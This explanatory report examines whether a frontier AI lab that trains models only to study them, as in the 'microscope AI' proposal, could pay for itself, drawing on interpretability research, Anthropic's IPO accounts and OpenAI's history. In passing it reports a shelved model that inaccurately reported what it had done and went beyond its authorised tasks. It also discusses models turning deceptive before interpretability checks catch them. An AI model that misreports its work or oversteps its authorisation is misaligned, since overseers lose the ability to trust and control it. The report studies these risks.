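# Financing a frontier AI lab that trains models only to study them

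## What a study-only lab is and what it would mean for one to be viable

A frontier AI lab trains models at or near the highest general capability reached so far. Training adjusts a model's billions of numerical parameters until it predicts its data well. This takes an enormous amount of processing capacity, called compute, and a leading model now costs its developer hundreds of millions to billions of dollars. Most developers that spend this much plan to earn it back through deployment, which means letting outside users work with the model, or having it act in the world, in return for money or influence.

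A study-only lab would train frontier models to learn from them, and would never offer the models, or their outputs on demand, to users. The idea comes from AI safety research, where the arguments for it are mostly about danger. Whether anyone could pay for such a lab is a separate question that depends a good deal on which labs count as study-only and what "viable" means.

### Microscope AI

The best-known version of the idea is microscope AI. In 2019, Chris Olah led a team at OpenAI that worked on interpretability, research that explains a model's behaviour from its internal computations. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (Hubinger, 2019) describes Olah's thinking and draws on a long exchange between the two, though Evan Hubinger warned that it was his own interpretation. Olah commented on the post that it was pretty accurate, and credited Nick Cammarata with the name "microscope AI".

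The developer trains a predictive model on a large body of data. Researchers then use interpretability tools to find out what the model has learned, rather than asking it for answers, and people use that knowledge to decide what to do. Olah's example is Google Translate. Someone who types in a sentence and reads the translation is using what safety researchers call a tool or oracle AI, which is useful for its output. A microscope would be an interface to all the linguistic knowledge implicit in the translation model, and nobody would need the translations.

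*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) added a check during training. The developer should use the tools to confirm that the model only predicts and does not optimise (search for actions that would achieve some goal), and should halt if they find it optimising. Hubinger wasn't sure the check could work. Anyone can ask a good enough model of the world which action would be best for a given agent, and answering probably takes some kind of search, so there may be no clear line between modelling and optimising. Even if there is one, the tools might find the optimisation only after the model had become deceptive.

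A lab would give up the revenue for safety reasons. Olah complained that safety researchers often talk about avoiding races to the bottom, yet seem to have accepted that they must build agents, AI systems that take actions themselves. He believes that agents trained by reinforcement learning (trial, error and reward) can go wrong in many more ways than models trained to predict. Steven Byrnes, commenting on the post, argued that a microscope AI cannot plan to manipulate anyone through its outputs because it does not model their downstream consequences. Having no outside users also reduces the risk of misuse. Developers put filters on their models, but Dario Amodei points out in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that they can discover ways around those filters only by stumbling on them in practice. A study-only lab would have no outside users to try them, though thieves could still steal the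 model.

Olah mostly agrees that agents will be more competitive than microscopes by default, and in 2019 he had more hope for other uses of interpretability, such as auditing a model before release. He later left OpenAI with Amodei to start Anthropic, which sells its models. Hubinger suggested that microscopes might last for quite some time if the tools are very good and the largest AI coalition has a strong lead over the next largest.

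In the 2020 paper, Hubinger split "competitive" into two tests. An approach meets the first, training competitiveness, if a team with a reasonable lead could use the training procedure "without completely throwing away that lead". It meets the second, performance competitiveness, if the finished product would do what people want advanced AI to do, including filling economic niches. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) renames the first test implementation competitiveness and ties both to the "alignment tax", roughly what a developer gives up by taking the safer route.

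Hubinger thought microscope AI would probably do well on the training part of the first test, since predictive models were already succeeding, but nobody knew how expensive it would be to extract what those models had learned. He called performance "perhaps the biggest question mark". A microscope is little help with fine motor control, or with many small decisions that nobody would hire a person to make. It might be enough for a small number of large decisions, such as those involved in running a company or directing research, because keeping a human in the loop adds little to their cost and some people may pay extra to deal with a human.

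These tests are related to the financial question but don't answer it. "Afford" in the first one refers to time and position, and Hubinger assumes the team already has the cash for the training run. The second is about usefulness to the economy, which is different from what a lab could charge for. Published knowledge helps people who paid nothing towards it, so a lab could pass both tests and still go bankrupt.

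Today's tools can extract a fair amount from small specialised models and rather little from frontier ones. A common tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a model's internal activity as a list of separate features, few of them active at once, which people can then try to label. In *Glyph*, Holland, Kumar and colleagues (2026) used it on existing medical models and found 397 concepts that predicted later disease in patients who had had abdominal CT scans. Of those concepts' 4,463 statistically significant links to later diagnoses, 74% held up at a second institution. At a third, in another state, 55% of the links from scans and radiology reports held up. In chess, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, extracted new concepts from AlphaZero, a program that had learned by playing itself, and four grandmasters then got better at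 solving positions that illustrated them. But even a faithful account of what a model has learned may describe the world poorly. In *From Observation to Insight*, Posner, Lei and Schölkopf (2026) describe models that predicted planetary orbits accurately without having learned Newtonian mechanics. Results in biology are also mixed. In *Discovery of a Hematopoietic Manifold in scGPT* (2026), researchers claim the first competitive algorithm extracted from a foundation model, but tests in *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability* (2026) indicate that one popular signal in such models reflects which genes are active together and adds nothing distinctive about which genes regulate which. Larger models are harder to interpret. Amodei reports that Anthropic found over 30 million features in one medium-sized commercial model, and he suspects that even a small model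 may contain a billion concepts. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) note that one of the finer-grained methods can already take thousands of GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip) on a model of nine billion parameters, and they call scaling it to frontier models intractable for now.

With current tools, a study-only lab at the frontier could not interpret most of the model it paid to train, so it would have to raise money partly on the expectation that the tools will improve.

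### Which labs count

Many young, research-led AI companies, often called neolabs, raise money before they have a product. Safe Superintelligence, which Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, is the best-known example. Such a lab operates like a study-only lab while it sells nothing, but its investors are paying for what it will eventually sell. Their investment is therefore only weak evidence that a lab that never sold access could raise money.

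A lab that sells some models and withholds one is not study-only, but it can use revenue from the models it sells to pay for the one it withholds. This works only while the lab has something else to sell, and the lab can still release the withheld model later.

Internal use is hard to classify. Every lab has to run a model in order to study it (Holland and colleagues ran theirs over patient records to see which features became active), so running a model cannot disqualify a lab from being study-only. A lab that also has the model write its code and plan its experiments is still study-only as defined here, because no outsider receives anything. But it is no longer doing microscope AI, because it relies on the model's outputs and lets the model act, and most of the safety reasons that Olah and Byrnes gave no longer apply. A lab that funds itself by having the model trade shares has deployed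 the model, even with no customers, because the model is acting in the world for money.

Some labs release their weights, the trained parameters, for anyone to download for free. This gives up the income from selling access, so these labs face much the same funding gap as a study-only lab. Releasing weights is still deployment, because outsiders can run the model for any purpose and the lab cannot take it back. Funders of open-weight models may also want things that only wide use can bring, such as influence over what other developers build on.

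A lab can sell discoveries and still be study-only if buyers receive the findings but cannot put further questions to the model. The definition includes the words "on demand" to make this distinction. A consultancy that puts clients' questions to the model and sends back the answers does not qualify, because it is selling access to the model through an intermediary.

Selling interpretations of models is close to this, and the interpretability company Goodfire already does it. Its *Extracting insights from an epigenomics foundation model* describes interpreting a model for Prima Mente, an AI neuroscience firm, and finding a new class of possible blood markers for Alzheimer's disease. The medical evidence is early. According to Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers*, a simple classifier built on the finding scored 0.78 on an independent group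 of 25 people, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, with a confidence interval from 0.56 to 0.95. This work doesn't make Goodfire a study-only lab, because Prima Mente trained the model, but Goodfire does have a customer for the kind of work a study-only lab would be good at.

The strictest case is a lab that reads its model and never runs it on outside problems, which is microscope AI proper. Daniel Filan, reviewing Hubinger's post about a year after it appeared, suggested Go as a test of what such a lab gives up. Strong Go programs had changed how people play, but people had learned from the programs' outputs, namely their moves and estimated chances of winning. He knew of no new Go knowledge that had come from looking inside the programs. The chess result came later and partly addresses his point, although it is one result in one game.

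### Four meanings of viable

In the weakest sense, a study-only lab is viable if it can raise enough money once to pay for one large training run and a few years of study. A single wealthy backer can provide that.

Raising money repeatedly is much harder, because new funders look at what the last round paid for before they fund the next. A lab without customers can show them scientific results or a higher valuation from other investors, but a higher valuation persuades them only while some later investor expects profits.

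A lab covers its costs when its spending is at least matched by dependable income, such as sales of its discoveries or returns from an endowment. It then no longer needs to persuade anyone new to fund it.

Staying at the frontier means that the lab keeps training models about as capable as the best commercial ones, whose developers can put their revenue into the next model. If the first run costs *C* and each generation of models costs *g* times the one before, *n* generations cost *C*(*gⁿ* − 1)/(*g* − 1). If costs triple each time (a number chosen for easy arithmetic), four generations cost 40*C*, and the fourth alone costs 27*C*. A lab that raised just enough for its first run would have a fortieth of what it needed for all four. If it raised the same sum for each generation, it would stay solvent, but by the fourth it would be spending one twenty-seventh of what its rivals spent.

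A study-only lab may not need frontier models, and its viability depends partly on whether it does. If its purpose is to understand the dangers of the most capable systems, older models may lack the behaviour that matters. Olah also had a scientific reason for wanting better models. He thought that their concepts get crisper as capability rises, up to about the human level, and grow more alien after that, because stronger image classifiers had been easier to interpret than weaker ones. Filan did not find this convincing. If the purpose is medical or scientific discovery, the results so far favour small specialised models, partly because nobody can yet interpret the large ones in any detail.

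### Where the money could come from

The providers of money differ mainly in what they want back and how long they will wait for it.

| Source | What the provider expects back | What that means for a study-only lab |
|---|---|---|
| Equity: investors buy part of the company | Shares that they can later sell for much more, and often a say in decisions | Investors can wait for years, but somebody has to expect profits in the end |
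| Debt: loans and bonds | Interest and repayment on fixed dates, often with a claim on chips or buildings | Hard to get without a steady income |
| Vendor financing: a supplier, such as a chip maker, invests in or lends to its own customer | Orders for its goods, plus a stake or repayment | The supplier gains from the orders even if the lab has no users |
| Revenue: customers pay | Something that works for them | The lab can sell findings, licences or readings of other firms' models, but no access to its own |
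| Grants: philanthropists give | Progress on the donor's mission, usually with no repayment | Fits the purpose well, if donors can give enough |
| State budgets: governments pay | Public benefit, security or prestige, and accountability to officials | Can continue for decades, or stop when a government changes its mind |

A lab can combine several of these sources, but debt and vendor financing depend on other funding. A lender to a company without income relies on shareholders to keep putting money in, or on being able to sell the chips if they stop. A supplier that finances its customer also needs that customer to survive long enough to place the next order. A private study-only lab therefore depends mostly on equity. But investors who buy shares in a lab that has promised never to deploy its models may be paying partly for the chance that it will break the promise.

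## What frontier training costs when there are no customers

A frontier developer has five main costs: the final training run, the experiments and failed runs that come before it, buying or making training data, staff, and running the released model for users, which the industry calls serving or inference. The experiments and failed runs need the same kind of chips as the final run. A study-only lab would avoid the cost of serving customers but would still have the other four.

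For a long time, outsiders could only estimate the size of each cost. To prepare for selling shares to the public, Anthropic published its accounts in October 2026, and they give a fairly good picture of one developer's spending.

### Final runs and the experiments before them

Developers use more compute on the research that leads up to a model than on the final training run. The best evidence is *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, by Epoch AI, a research organisation that estimates AI companies' spending and computing use. Epoch AI had earlier estimated that most of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024 went to research and experiments. It then looked at two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, whose recent stock market listings had provided figures for their spending on R&D compute. Both have published most of their models, so Epoch AI could also estimate how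 much compute their final runs had used. It found that final runs took a minority of R&D compute at all three companies, which differ a lot in size and business model.

The result makes sense, though the sample is only three companies and the final-run figures are estimates. Developers test ideas at smaller scales first to avoid spending $500 million on a run that fails. Some of the experiments are also for later models or products, so a lab that wanted only one model could probably run fewer.

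The cost of a run also depends on whether the lab rents its chips or buys them. Suppose a lab buys chips that last four years and uses them for a three-month run. The run uses up a sixteenth of their life, so an accountant might charge it a sixteenth of the price, but the lab still has to pay the whole price. Many developers rent from cloud companies instead, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) distinguishes the compute a developer uses from the compute it owns. A study-only lab that buys chips needs much more money at the start, and has to decide what to do with them after the run.

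Outside estimates of a company's total spending can be far off. Working from press reports of Anthropic's own projections, Epoch AI estimated that Anthropic spent $9.7 billion in 2025, the sum of $4.5 billion in revenue and a projected loss of $5.2 billion. The same reports gave $4.1 billion for training, and implied $2.7 billion for serving because Anthropic was keeping 40% of its revenue after serving costs. Reuters later saw a draft of Anthropic's IPO prospectus. According to Business Standard's *Anthropic's IPO filings*, which carried the Reuters report, operating expenses in 2025 were $12.65 billion. Epoch AI was much closer on compute, at $6.8 billion against an actual $7.33 billion. Part of the gap in total spending is probably because the projected loss left out depreciation, which the prospectus counts. Anyone budgeting for a lab from estimates like these should allow for an error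 of about a quarter.

### Anthropic's accounts

Anthropic filed its prospectus on 26 October 2026 and added third-quarter results on 2 November in *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Its shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November. According to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026), the company raised $81.3 billion from the public offering, the largest on record, and another $26 billion from AMD, Broadcom, Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC. All six make chips or supply computing capacity, so the $26 billion is close to vendor financing.

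The main figures, in billions of dollars, are:

| | 2025 | January to June 2026 | July to September 2026 | January to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 4.59 | 16.29 | 16.96 | 33.24 |
| Compute and infrastructure | 7.33 | 8.95 | 9.86 | 18.81 |
| All operating expenses | 12.65 | 16.98 | 17.5 | 34.5 |
| Operating loss | 8.06 | 0.69 | 0.57 | 1.26 |
| Accounting charge on convertible notes and similar items | 34.3 | 72.4 | 21.9 | 94.3 |
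| Net loss | 41.9 | 80.7 | 23.3 | 104.0 |

Most of these numbers appear in Nolan (2026), *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, and *Anthropic*, a profile by the private research firm Sacra. Net losses for 2025 come from Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months*. The operating loss for 2025 and the operating expenses for the half-year and the nine months are calculated from the other rows.

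Anthropic's net loss of $104 billion is a very bad guide to what it costs to run a frontier lab. Anthropic had borrowed money through convertible notes, which are loans that investors can swap for shares. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* explains that the notes became more valuable to their holders as the company's valuation rose, and that accounting rules make Anthropic record that increase as a loss. Anthropic spent no cash on this loss. Its operations brought in $6.6 billion more cash than they used in the first nine months of 2026, according to Sacra.

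The operating loss is much more relevant here. Anthropic had an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and an operating loss of $567 million in the third. Nolan reports that the company blamed the loss mainly on compute bought under short-term commitments, which costs it significantly more than compute under its multi-year deals. It also took about $2 billion in charges for matching its employees' donations, which are unrelated to building models.

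Anthropic uses compute in several parts of its business and does not disclose how it decides the split. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimated the split for the first half of 2026. Of $8.95 billion in compute spending, $2.38 billion went to serving paying customers and at most $640 million to free access to Claude, Anthropic's family of models. That leaves at least $5.93 billion, about two-thirds of the total, for training, research and Anthropic's own use of Claude. A year earlier, the same three figures were $1.02 billion, $119 million and $1.20 billion.

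Research compute grew about fivefold in a year, while the cost of serving customers slightly more than doubled and revenue grew fourteenfold. Anthropic was short of compute throughout, so it may have served fewer people than it could have. Its serving costs would have been higher with more chips.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, observes that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand, and concludes that it had spent very little money. This is a bit generous, because $65 billion of the money raised came from a round announced in May 2026, which Anthropic has had little time to spend. But his point still holds, because from the start of 2025 to the end of September 2026, Anthropic's revenue was $37.8 billion and its compute and infrastructure cost $26.1 billion. Customers therefore covered the whole compute bill, with some left over for salaries.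 At a study-only lab with the same compute, funders would have to cover the whole bill.

A lab can have many customers and still need a lot of outside money, as OpenAI does. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* relays OpenAI's audited figures for 2025, which the journalist Ed Zitron obtained and the *Financial Times* verified. OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion, for an operating loss of $20.92 billion. Almost half of the costs were payments to Microsoft, its largest compute supplier. Investors were willing to fund that one-year loss, which is larger than most of the budgets worked out below for a study-only lab, but they were buying part of a company with fast-growing sales.

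### What a lab saves by having no customers

Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic spent 34% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 on serving, marketing and the cut that cloud platforms take for reselling Claude. That comes to about $5.5 billion, roughly what Anthropic would have saved if it had had no customers.

It would also have lost $16.3 billion of revenue. Its operating loss for the six months would have been about $11.4 billion instead of $0.7 billion.

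That calculation describes Anthropic without its customers, and a study-only lab could be much smaller. Of the $11.4 billion, between about $5.9 billion and $6.6 billion was compute for research, training and internal use. The remaining $5 billion or so paid for people, data, management and everything else. Anthropic had 5,300 employees at the end of September, but a lab that sells nothing would need no sales engineers or app developers. It could train one model instead of several at different prices. It would not have to make the model pleasant to use, although it might need to do some of that work to study how models behave after they are trained to be assistants.

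A lab that trains models only to study them might also save on internal use. Anthropic's research compute includes what its staff use when they run Claude themselves. A lab that strictly followed the microscope proposal would avoid this cost, but its researchers would work more slowly than those at other labs. The accounts don't show whether it would save money overall.

Some costs, such as cash pay, would probably be higher. Anthropic pays its staff partly in shares. Nolan reports that without stock-based pay and charitable contributions, Anthropic's official operating loss of $693 million in the first half of 2026 would have been a profit of $1.6 billion, so those two items came to about $2.3 billion. Shares in a lab that never sells anything may be worth little, so such a lab would have to pay more in cash or find people who will accept less.

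Compute contracts are a bigger problem because suppliers want long commitments. The Tech Portal puts Anthropic's purchases and leases at about $895.4 billion, with $69.8 billion due within twelve months. Tom's Hardware reviewed the largest deals and found that Anthropic must pay Google and Amazon a minimum whether or not it uses the capacity, and can leave only if the supplier seriously breaks the contract. Its leases on Google-designed chips from Broadcom last five years. Anthropic can sign such contracts because it expects to sell whatever capacity it doesn't need for research. A study-only lab that wanted a large number of chips for three months would have to keep paying for years after it stopped using them, or buy short-term compute at the higher price that pushed Anthropic back into a loss.

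Short-term computing capacity is available at the scale a frontier training run needs. Anthropic has a deal with SpaceXAI, the AI company owned by Elon Musk's SpaceX, that will cost about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery. After the initial periods end in early 2027, either side can cancel with 90 days' notice. A $500 million run would cost about as much as a sixth of that capacity for one month. A lab with the cash could presumably rent that much, unless suppliers gave priority to larger customers.

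Developers with customers can also keep their chips busy. Anthropic treats its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", so it can in principle move chips from research to serving when demand is high. A study-only lab has no customers to serve with idle chips, although it could rent them out. Epoch AI notes that SpaceX has changed its business to rent some of its data-centre capacity to other companies, including Anthropic and Google. Renting out chips would not break a promise never to deploy a model, but the lab would then be funding itself by helping other developers deploy theirs.

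### What it costs to do the studying

A study-only lab would also have to pay to run the model for research and for the interpretability work that is its whole reason to exist. There is no actual bill yet, but a rough calculation shows how widely the cost could vary.

Suppose that the fine-grained method that Barez and colleagues discuss takes 5,000 GPU-hours on a model of nine billion parameters, and that a GPU costs $3 an hour to rent. The 5,000 and the $3 are both assumptions. One application of the method would then cost $15,000, which is trivial. But frontier models are much larger. Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters according to Sacra, or about 310 times as many. What happens next depends on how the cost of the method grows:

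- If the cost grows in proportion to the number of parameters, applying the method to a model of that size costs about $5 million, or 1% of a $500 million run.
- If the cost grows with the square of the number of parameters, it comes to about $1.5 billion, or three times the run.

Neither of these is a forecast. It would be surprising if Barez and colleagues had called this kind of scaling intractable over a $5 million bill, but the obstacle may be that the method fails at that scale however much money the lab has. In that case the lab would have to pay researchers to invent a better one, and nobody knows how long that would take.

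The cost also depends on how often the lab examines the model. In Hubinger's version of microscope AI, the developer examines the model during training and stops if there are signs that it is optimising. Twenty such checks would cost about $100 million on the first assumption and about $29 billion on the second. A lab that could afford to examine the finished model might not be able to afford the checks during training, which would provide much of the safety benefit.

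The lab would then have to interpret its results. Amodei suspects that even a small model may contain a billion concepts. A person who spent one minute on each and worked 2,000 hours a year would need more than 8,000 years to get through them, so the lab would need an AI system to do most of the sorting and labeling. It could use its own model, which would mean relying on the outputs of the thing it is trying to check, or pay another developer for access. Either way, it would have to pay for inference, though the bill need not be large. At one cent per concept, a billion labels would cost $10 million.

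Interpretability costs are unlikely to determine whether the lab is affordable unless they grow much faster than model size. Training usually costs more, and its cost is easier to predict.

### A four-year bill

Suppose the lab's first final training run costs $500 million, which is fairly modest for the end of 2026. If Anthropic used a third of its research compute for final runs in the first half of the year, those runs cost about $2 billion, spread over however many models it trained.

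The cost's growth rate matters more than its starting level. The best available figures are for companies' total compute spending, which appears to be growing three- or fourfold a year. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's growth at fourfold a year, which fits the rise in its nine-month compute bill from $4.4 billion in 2025 to $18.8 billion in 2026. Anthropic's spending had grown about threefold the year before. OpenAI has committed to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, which Epoch AI describes as roughly triple its 2025 budget. Epoch AI thinks Anthropic was almost certainly well behind OpenAI in compute in 2025, so some of Anthropic's faster growth is catch-up.

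These totals include serving, which a study-only lab doesn't pay for. At Anthropic, at least, research compute has been growing faster than serving, so serving isn't the main cause of the increase. A more serious worry is that the cost of final runs may rise more slowly than the totals, because a company could put most of its extra chips into experiments. A sensible central assumption is therefore that costs triple each year, with doubling as the slow case and quadrupling as the fast one.

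If the lab trains one new frontier model each year, the final runs cost the following, in billions of dollars:

| Growth per year | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Final runs, four years | All research compute, if final runs are a third of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two times | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 7.5 | 22.5 |
| Three times | 0.5 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 13.5 | 20 | 60 |
| Four times | 0.5 | 2 | 8 | 32 | 42.5 | 127.5 |

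Funders would have to care about the last column. A lab that raised $20 billion for four years of final runs would run out of money at the start of the fourth year, because it would also need compute for the experiments that come before each run. By then it would have spent $19.5 billion on research compute, and it would need about $40 billion more for the fourth year alone.

The fast case is hard to believe for a full four years because it implies spending $96 billion on research compute in the fourth year. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest compute deals will cost an average of about $103 billion a year once the suppliers have delivered the capacity. That covers everything Anthropic does, including serving customers. Some developers may well spend that much on research alone by 2030, but a lab with no revenue would need gifts or new investment every year to match them.

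A lab can cut the bill a great deal if it gives up on matching the frontier every year. With costs tripling each year, and final runs at a third of research compute, the options compare as follows, again in billions of dollars:

| Plan | Final runs, four years | All research compute, four years |
|---|---|---|
| A new frontier model every year | 20 | 60 |
| A new frontier model in years 1 and 3 only | 5 | 15 |
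| A new model every year, one year behind the frontier | 6.7 | 20 |
| One frontier model, then stop | 0.5 | 1.5 |

A lab that stays a year behind pays each year what the frontier developers paid the year before, which divides its bill by the annual growth factor in their spending. It would probably pay even less, since better chips and methods make a given level of capability cheaper to reach over time. It might also need fewer experiments if it could copy what others had worked out, and a larger share of its research compute should then go to final runs. Epoch AI looked for this effect in its comparison of the three companies. MiniMax did have a higher share than OpenAI, but Z.ai did not, and Epoch AI considers the evidence inconclusive. If a follower could raise the share to half, more than Epoch AI found at any of the three, its four-year bill would fall from $20 billion to about $13 billion.

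However, the follower's bill stays the same fraction of the frontier developers' bill, and it still triples every year. In its fifth year, the lab would need as much as a frontier developer spent the year before. A lab that is a year behind would also often be training a model similar to one that others had already released for anyone to download, and a funder might ask why it doesn't study that one instead.

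A lab that trained one model and stopped could set its budget in advance. On these assumptions, research compute would cost about $1.5 billion. Staff would cost another $900 million over three years of study if the lab employed 300 people at $1 million each per year, a guess that covers salaries, offices and data. This would be small next to the cost of a four-year programme at the frontier, but it is more than half the cost of research compute for a single model. The total comes to about $2.4 billion, plus between $5 million and $1.5 billion each time the lab applies the most expensive kind of interpretability method to the whole model. The lab would also have to pay a premium for short-term compute, or find a supplier willing to provide a large cluster for several months without requiring five years of payments.

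## The case that a safety-minded lab must deploy

OpenAI and Anthropic both began as research labs with nothing to sell, and both said that they wanted advanced AI to turn out well for everyone. Both now sell access to their models. The usual defence is that a lab with this aim has no other way to pay for its work:

- Researchers need frontier models to study the dangers of advanced AI.
- Frontier models cost more than donors will give.
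- Investors have enough money, but they want revenue.
- So the lab has to sell its models.

Some defenders add that customers teach a lab things about safety that it could not learn alone, and that a lab with a leading product has more influence over its rivals and the law. If they are right, a lab should deploy even if it already has all the money it needs.

### How OpenAI came to sell its models

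OpenAI (2015) described itself in *Introducing OpenAI* as a non-profit research company "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Its funders, including Elon Musk, Sam Altman, Peter Thiel and Amazon's cloud business, had committed $1 billion, of which OpenAI expected to spend only a tiny fraction in the next few years.

According to *OpenAI and Elon Musk* (OpenAI, 2024), Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman had planned to raise only $100 million. Musk told them to announce a much bigger number "to avoid sounding hopeless", and offered to cover whatever others did not provide. OpenAI says that Musk gave less than $45 million and other donors more than $90 million. In *Why OpenAI's structure must evolve to advance our mission*, OpenAI (2024) put the total at $137 million in cash, about a seventh of the pledge. OpenAI also got $1.8 million in compute credits and discounts from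 Amazon, and at least $50 million each from the cloud businesses of Microsoft and Google. OpenAI wrote both accounts during its legal fight with Musk, so it had a reason to play down his share.

In early 2017, OpenAI's leaders estimated how much compute they would need to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. They concluded that it would cost billions of dollars a year, far more than they thought a non-profit could raise. Later that year, an OpenAI system beat a top player of the video game Dota 2. According to the Associated Press' *Could anything but profit steer AI?*, Altman testified in 2026 that the win impressed Musk, who immediately said they had to find much more capital.

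In OpenAI's account, Musk and the others agreed they needed a for-profit company but fell out over who would control it. Musk wanted most of the shares, initial control of the board, and the job of chief executive. He withheld his donations during the talks, and Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, covered salaries and running costs. Musk left in February 2018. That year OpenAI raised just under $50 million of the $100 million it sought, according to Altman's testimony in The Verge's *Musk suspended his quarterly donations in 2017*. In December, Musk wrote to his former colleagues that even several hundred million dollars would not be enough and that they needed "billions per year immediately or forget it".

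In March 2019, OpenAI set up a for-profit company under the non-profit's control. Investors and employees could earn a limited return, and anything above the limit would go to the non-profit. *OpenAI LP* (OpenAI, 2019) set the limit for the first investors at 100 times their money. Someone who put in $10 million would reach it only after receiving $1 billion, as TechCrunch pointed out, so some people thought the limit was too high to matter. OpenAI removed the limits when it restructured in 2025.

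OpenAI said that the new company would still focus "exclusively on developing new AI technologies, not commercial products", and that it hoped to work out how to earn a return only after it had created safe AGI. It raised more than $100 million on those terms, then $1 billion from Microsoft.

Fifteen months after setting up the company, OpenAI began selling access to its language models through an API, an interface that lets other companies' software send requests to a model. OpenAI said in 2024 that it had needed to show its technology could earn revenue before AGI in order to raise more capital. At the time, it gave a slightly weaker reason, calling commercial products "one of the ways to make sure we have enough funding to succeed" (OpenAI, *OpenAI API*, 2020).

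### Anthropic's reasoning and the first Claude

Anthropic's founders, several of whom had worked at OpenAI, started the company in 2021. In Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), they explained that a major reason for its existence was the need to do safety research on frontier models. They gave several reasons:

- The most serious problems might appear only in systems close to human level, and researchers may not be able to make progress on them without such systems.
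- Some safety methods work only on large models. One is Constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and revises its own answers according to written principles.
- Researchers need to see how problems and remedies change as models grow.
- If large models turn out to be very dangerous, somebody has to produce convincing evidence of it, and Anthropic expected that only large models could supply it.

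Anthropic added that using someone else's model through an API would not be enough, because interpretability research and experiments with further training require a lab to develop its own systems.

In the document, Anthropic treated deployment mostly as a risk, because safety research might speed up the release of dangerous technology. It did not argue that it had to sell models to pay for them. When an Anthropic employee shared the document on the forum LessWrong, a critical commenter made the financial argument that large models are very expensive, "the money really needs to come from somewhere", and some releases and deals with companies such as Google seem necessary.

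Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and decided to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI launched ChatGPT that November. By March 2023, Anthropic had begun to deploy Claude, explaining that the gap between Claude and the best publicly available models had narrowed. With a smaller gap, a release would presumably do less to push other developers forward.

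Investors paid for that year of research at Anthropic. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who also gives money to AI safety research, led a $124 million round in 2021. Sam Bankman-Fried, who then ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, led a $580 million round in April 2022. For most of a year, Anthropic worked much like a study-only lab, though it was free to start selling at any time.

### Whether safety research needs frontier models

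If researchers can do good safety work on smaller or older models, a safety lab needs much less money, and the argument for selling loses most of its force.

Abilities sometimes appear abruptly as models grow. In one of Anthropic's examples, models go from almost never adding three-digit numbers correctly to doing it about 80% of the time after a slight increase in size. Anthropic takes this as a reason to study the largest models. One LessWrong commenter drew the opposite conclusion, arguing that if nobody can predict when abilities will appear, including dangerous ones, developers should stop scaling and work out exactly what changed between GPT-3 and GPT-4. In reply to a similar worry, an Anthropic employee said that even abrupt changes usually take place over a tenfold or larger increase in compute, but could not rule out faster ones.

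The commenter's proposal would have been cheap for a study-only lab, at least if OpenAI had shared its models. In 2026, another commenter called it a missed opportunity. The next jump in ability will probably be much harder to describe than learning arithmetic, and therefore harder to study.

Recent events give Anthropic's side some support. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that tests found more deceptive behaviour than in the previous model. In some tests it did not accurately report what it had done, and it tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back. Researchers who had studied only the older model would have underestimated both problems.

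But the cause may not have been greater capability. In an interview relayed by Reporter.gr's *Η OpenAI ακυρώνει την κυκλοφορία νέου μοντέλου τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between keeping a model within its limits and stopping it from being lazy when it meets obstacles. GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than its predecessor. If OpenAI's efforts to make it persistent also made it overstep, the problem came at least partly from training a model to be a good worker. A microscope lab that trained its model only to predict might never see this behaviour. To study it, the lab would have to train its models much as commercial developers do and let them act in tests.

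The need for frontier models also varies by research method. Interpretability researchers cannot yet read most of what is inside a frontier model, so they may lose little by working on smaller ones. Researchers who test how models behave have much more to gain from the newest systems. Neither group necessarily has to pay for the training run. Anthropic was right that an API gives researchers too little access, but researchers can examine open-weight models directly.

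### Whether donors and investors would have paid without a product

OpenAI's experience is weaker evidence about donors than it first appears. In 2018, it was raising money just after its best-known donor had left in a dispute about control. Few people outside the field knew how valuable language models would become. Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, testified that even at Microsoft most people were very sceptical of OpenAI's claims. Karan Girotra, a professor at Cornell Tech, told the Associated Press that people can build big things with non-profit money alone, but that uncertainty about AI made early OpenAI a risky investment. Donors today have much better evidence that the technology works.

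They would also have to give far more. The $50 million that OpenAI raised in 2018 would pay for a tenth of the $500 million final run assumed above. Altman said in 2019 that OpenAI would probably need more capital than any non-profit had ever raised. Fortune's *OpenAI will need more capital than any non-profit has ever raised* (2019) puts the charity United Way's fundraising at $4.6 billion a year. OpenAI was then estimating that AGI would cost something like $10 billion in total, a little over two years of United Way's income. Donors do give sums of that size, but United Way's donations go to a large network of local charities rather than to one laboratory.

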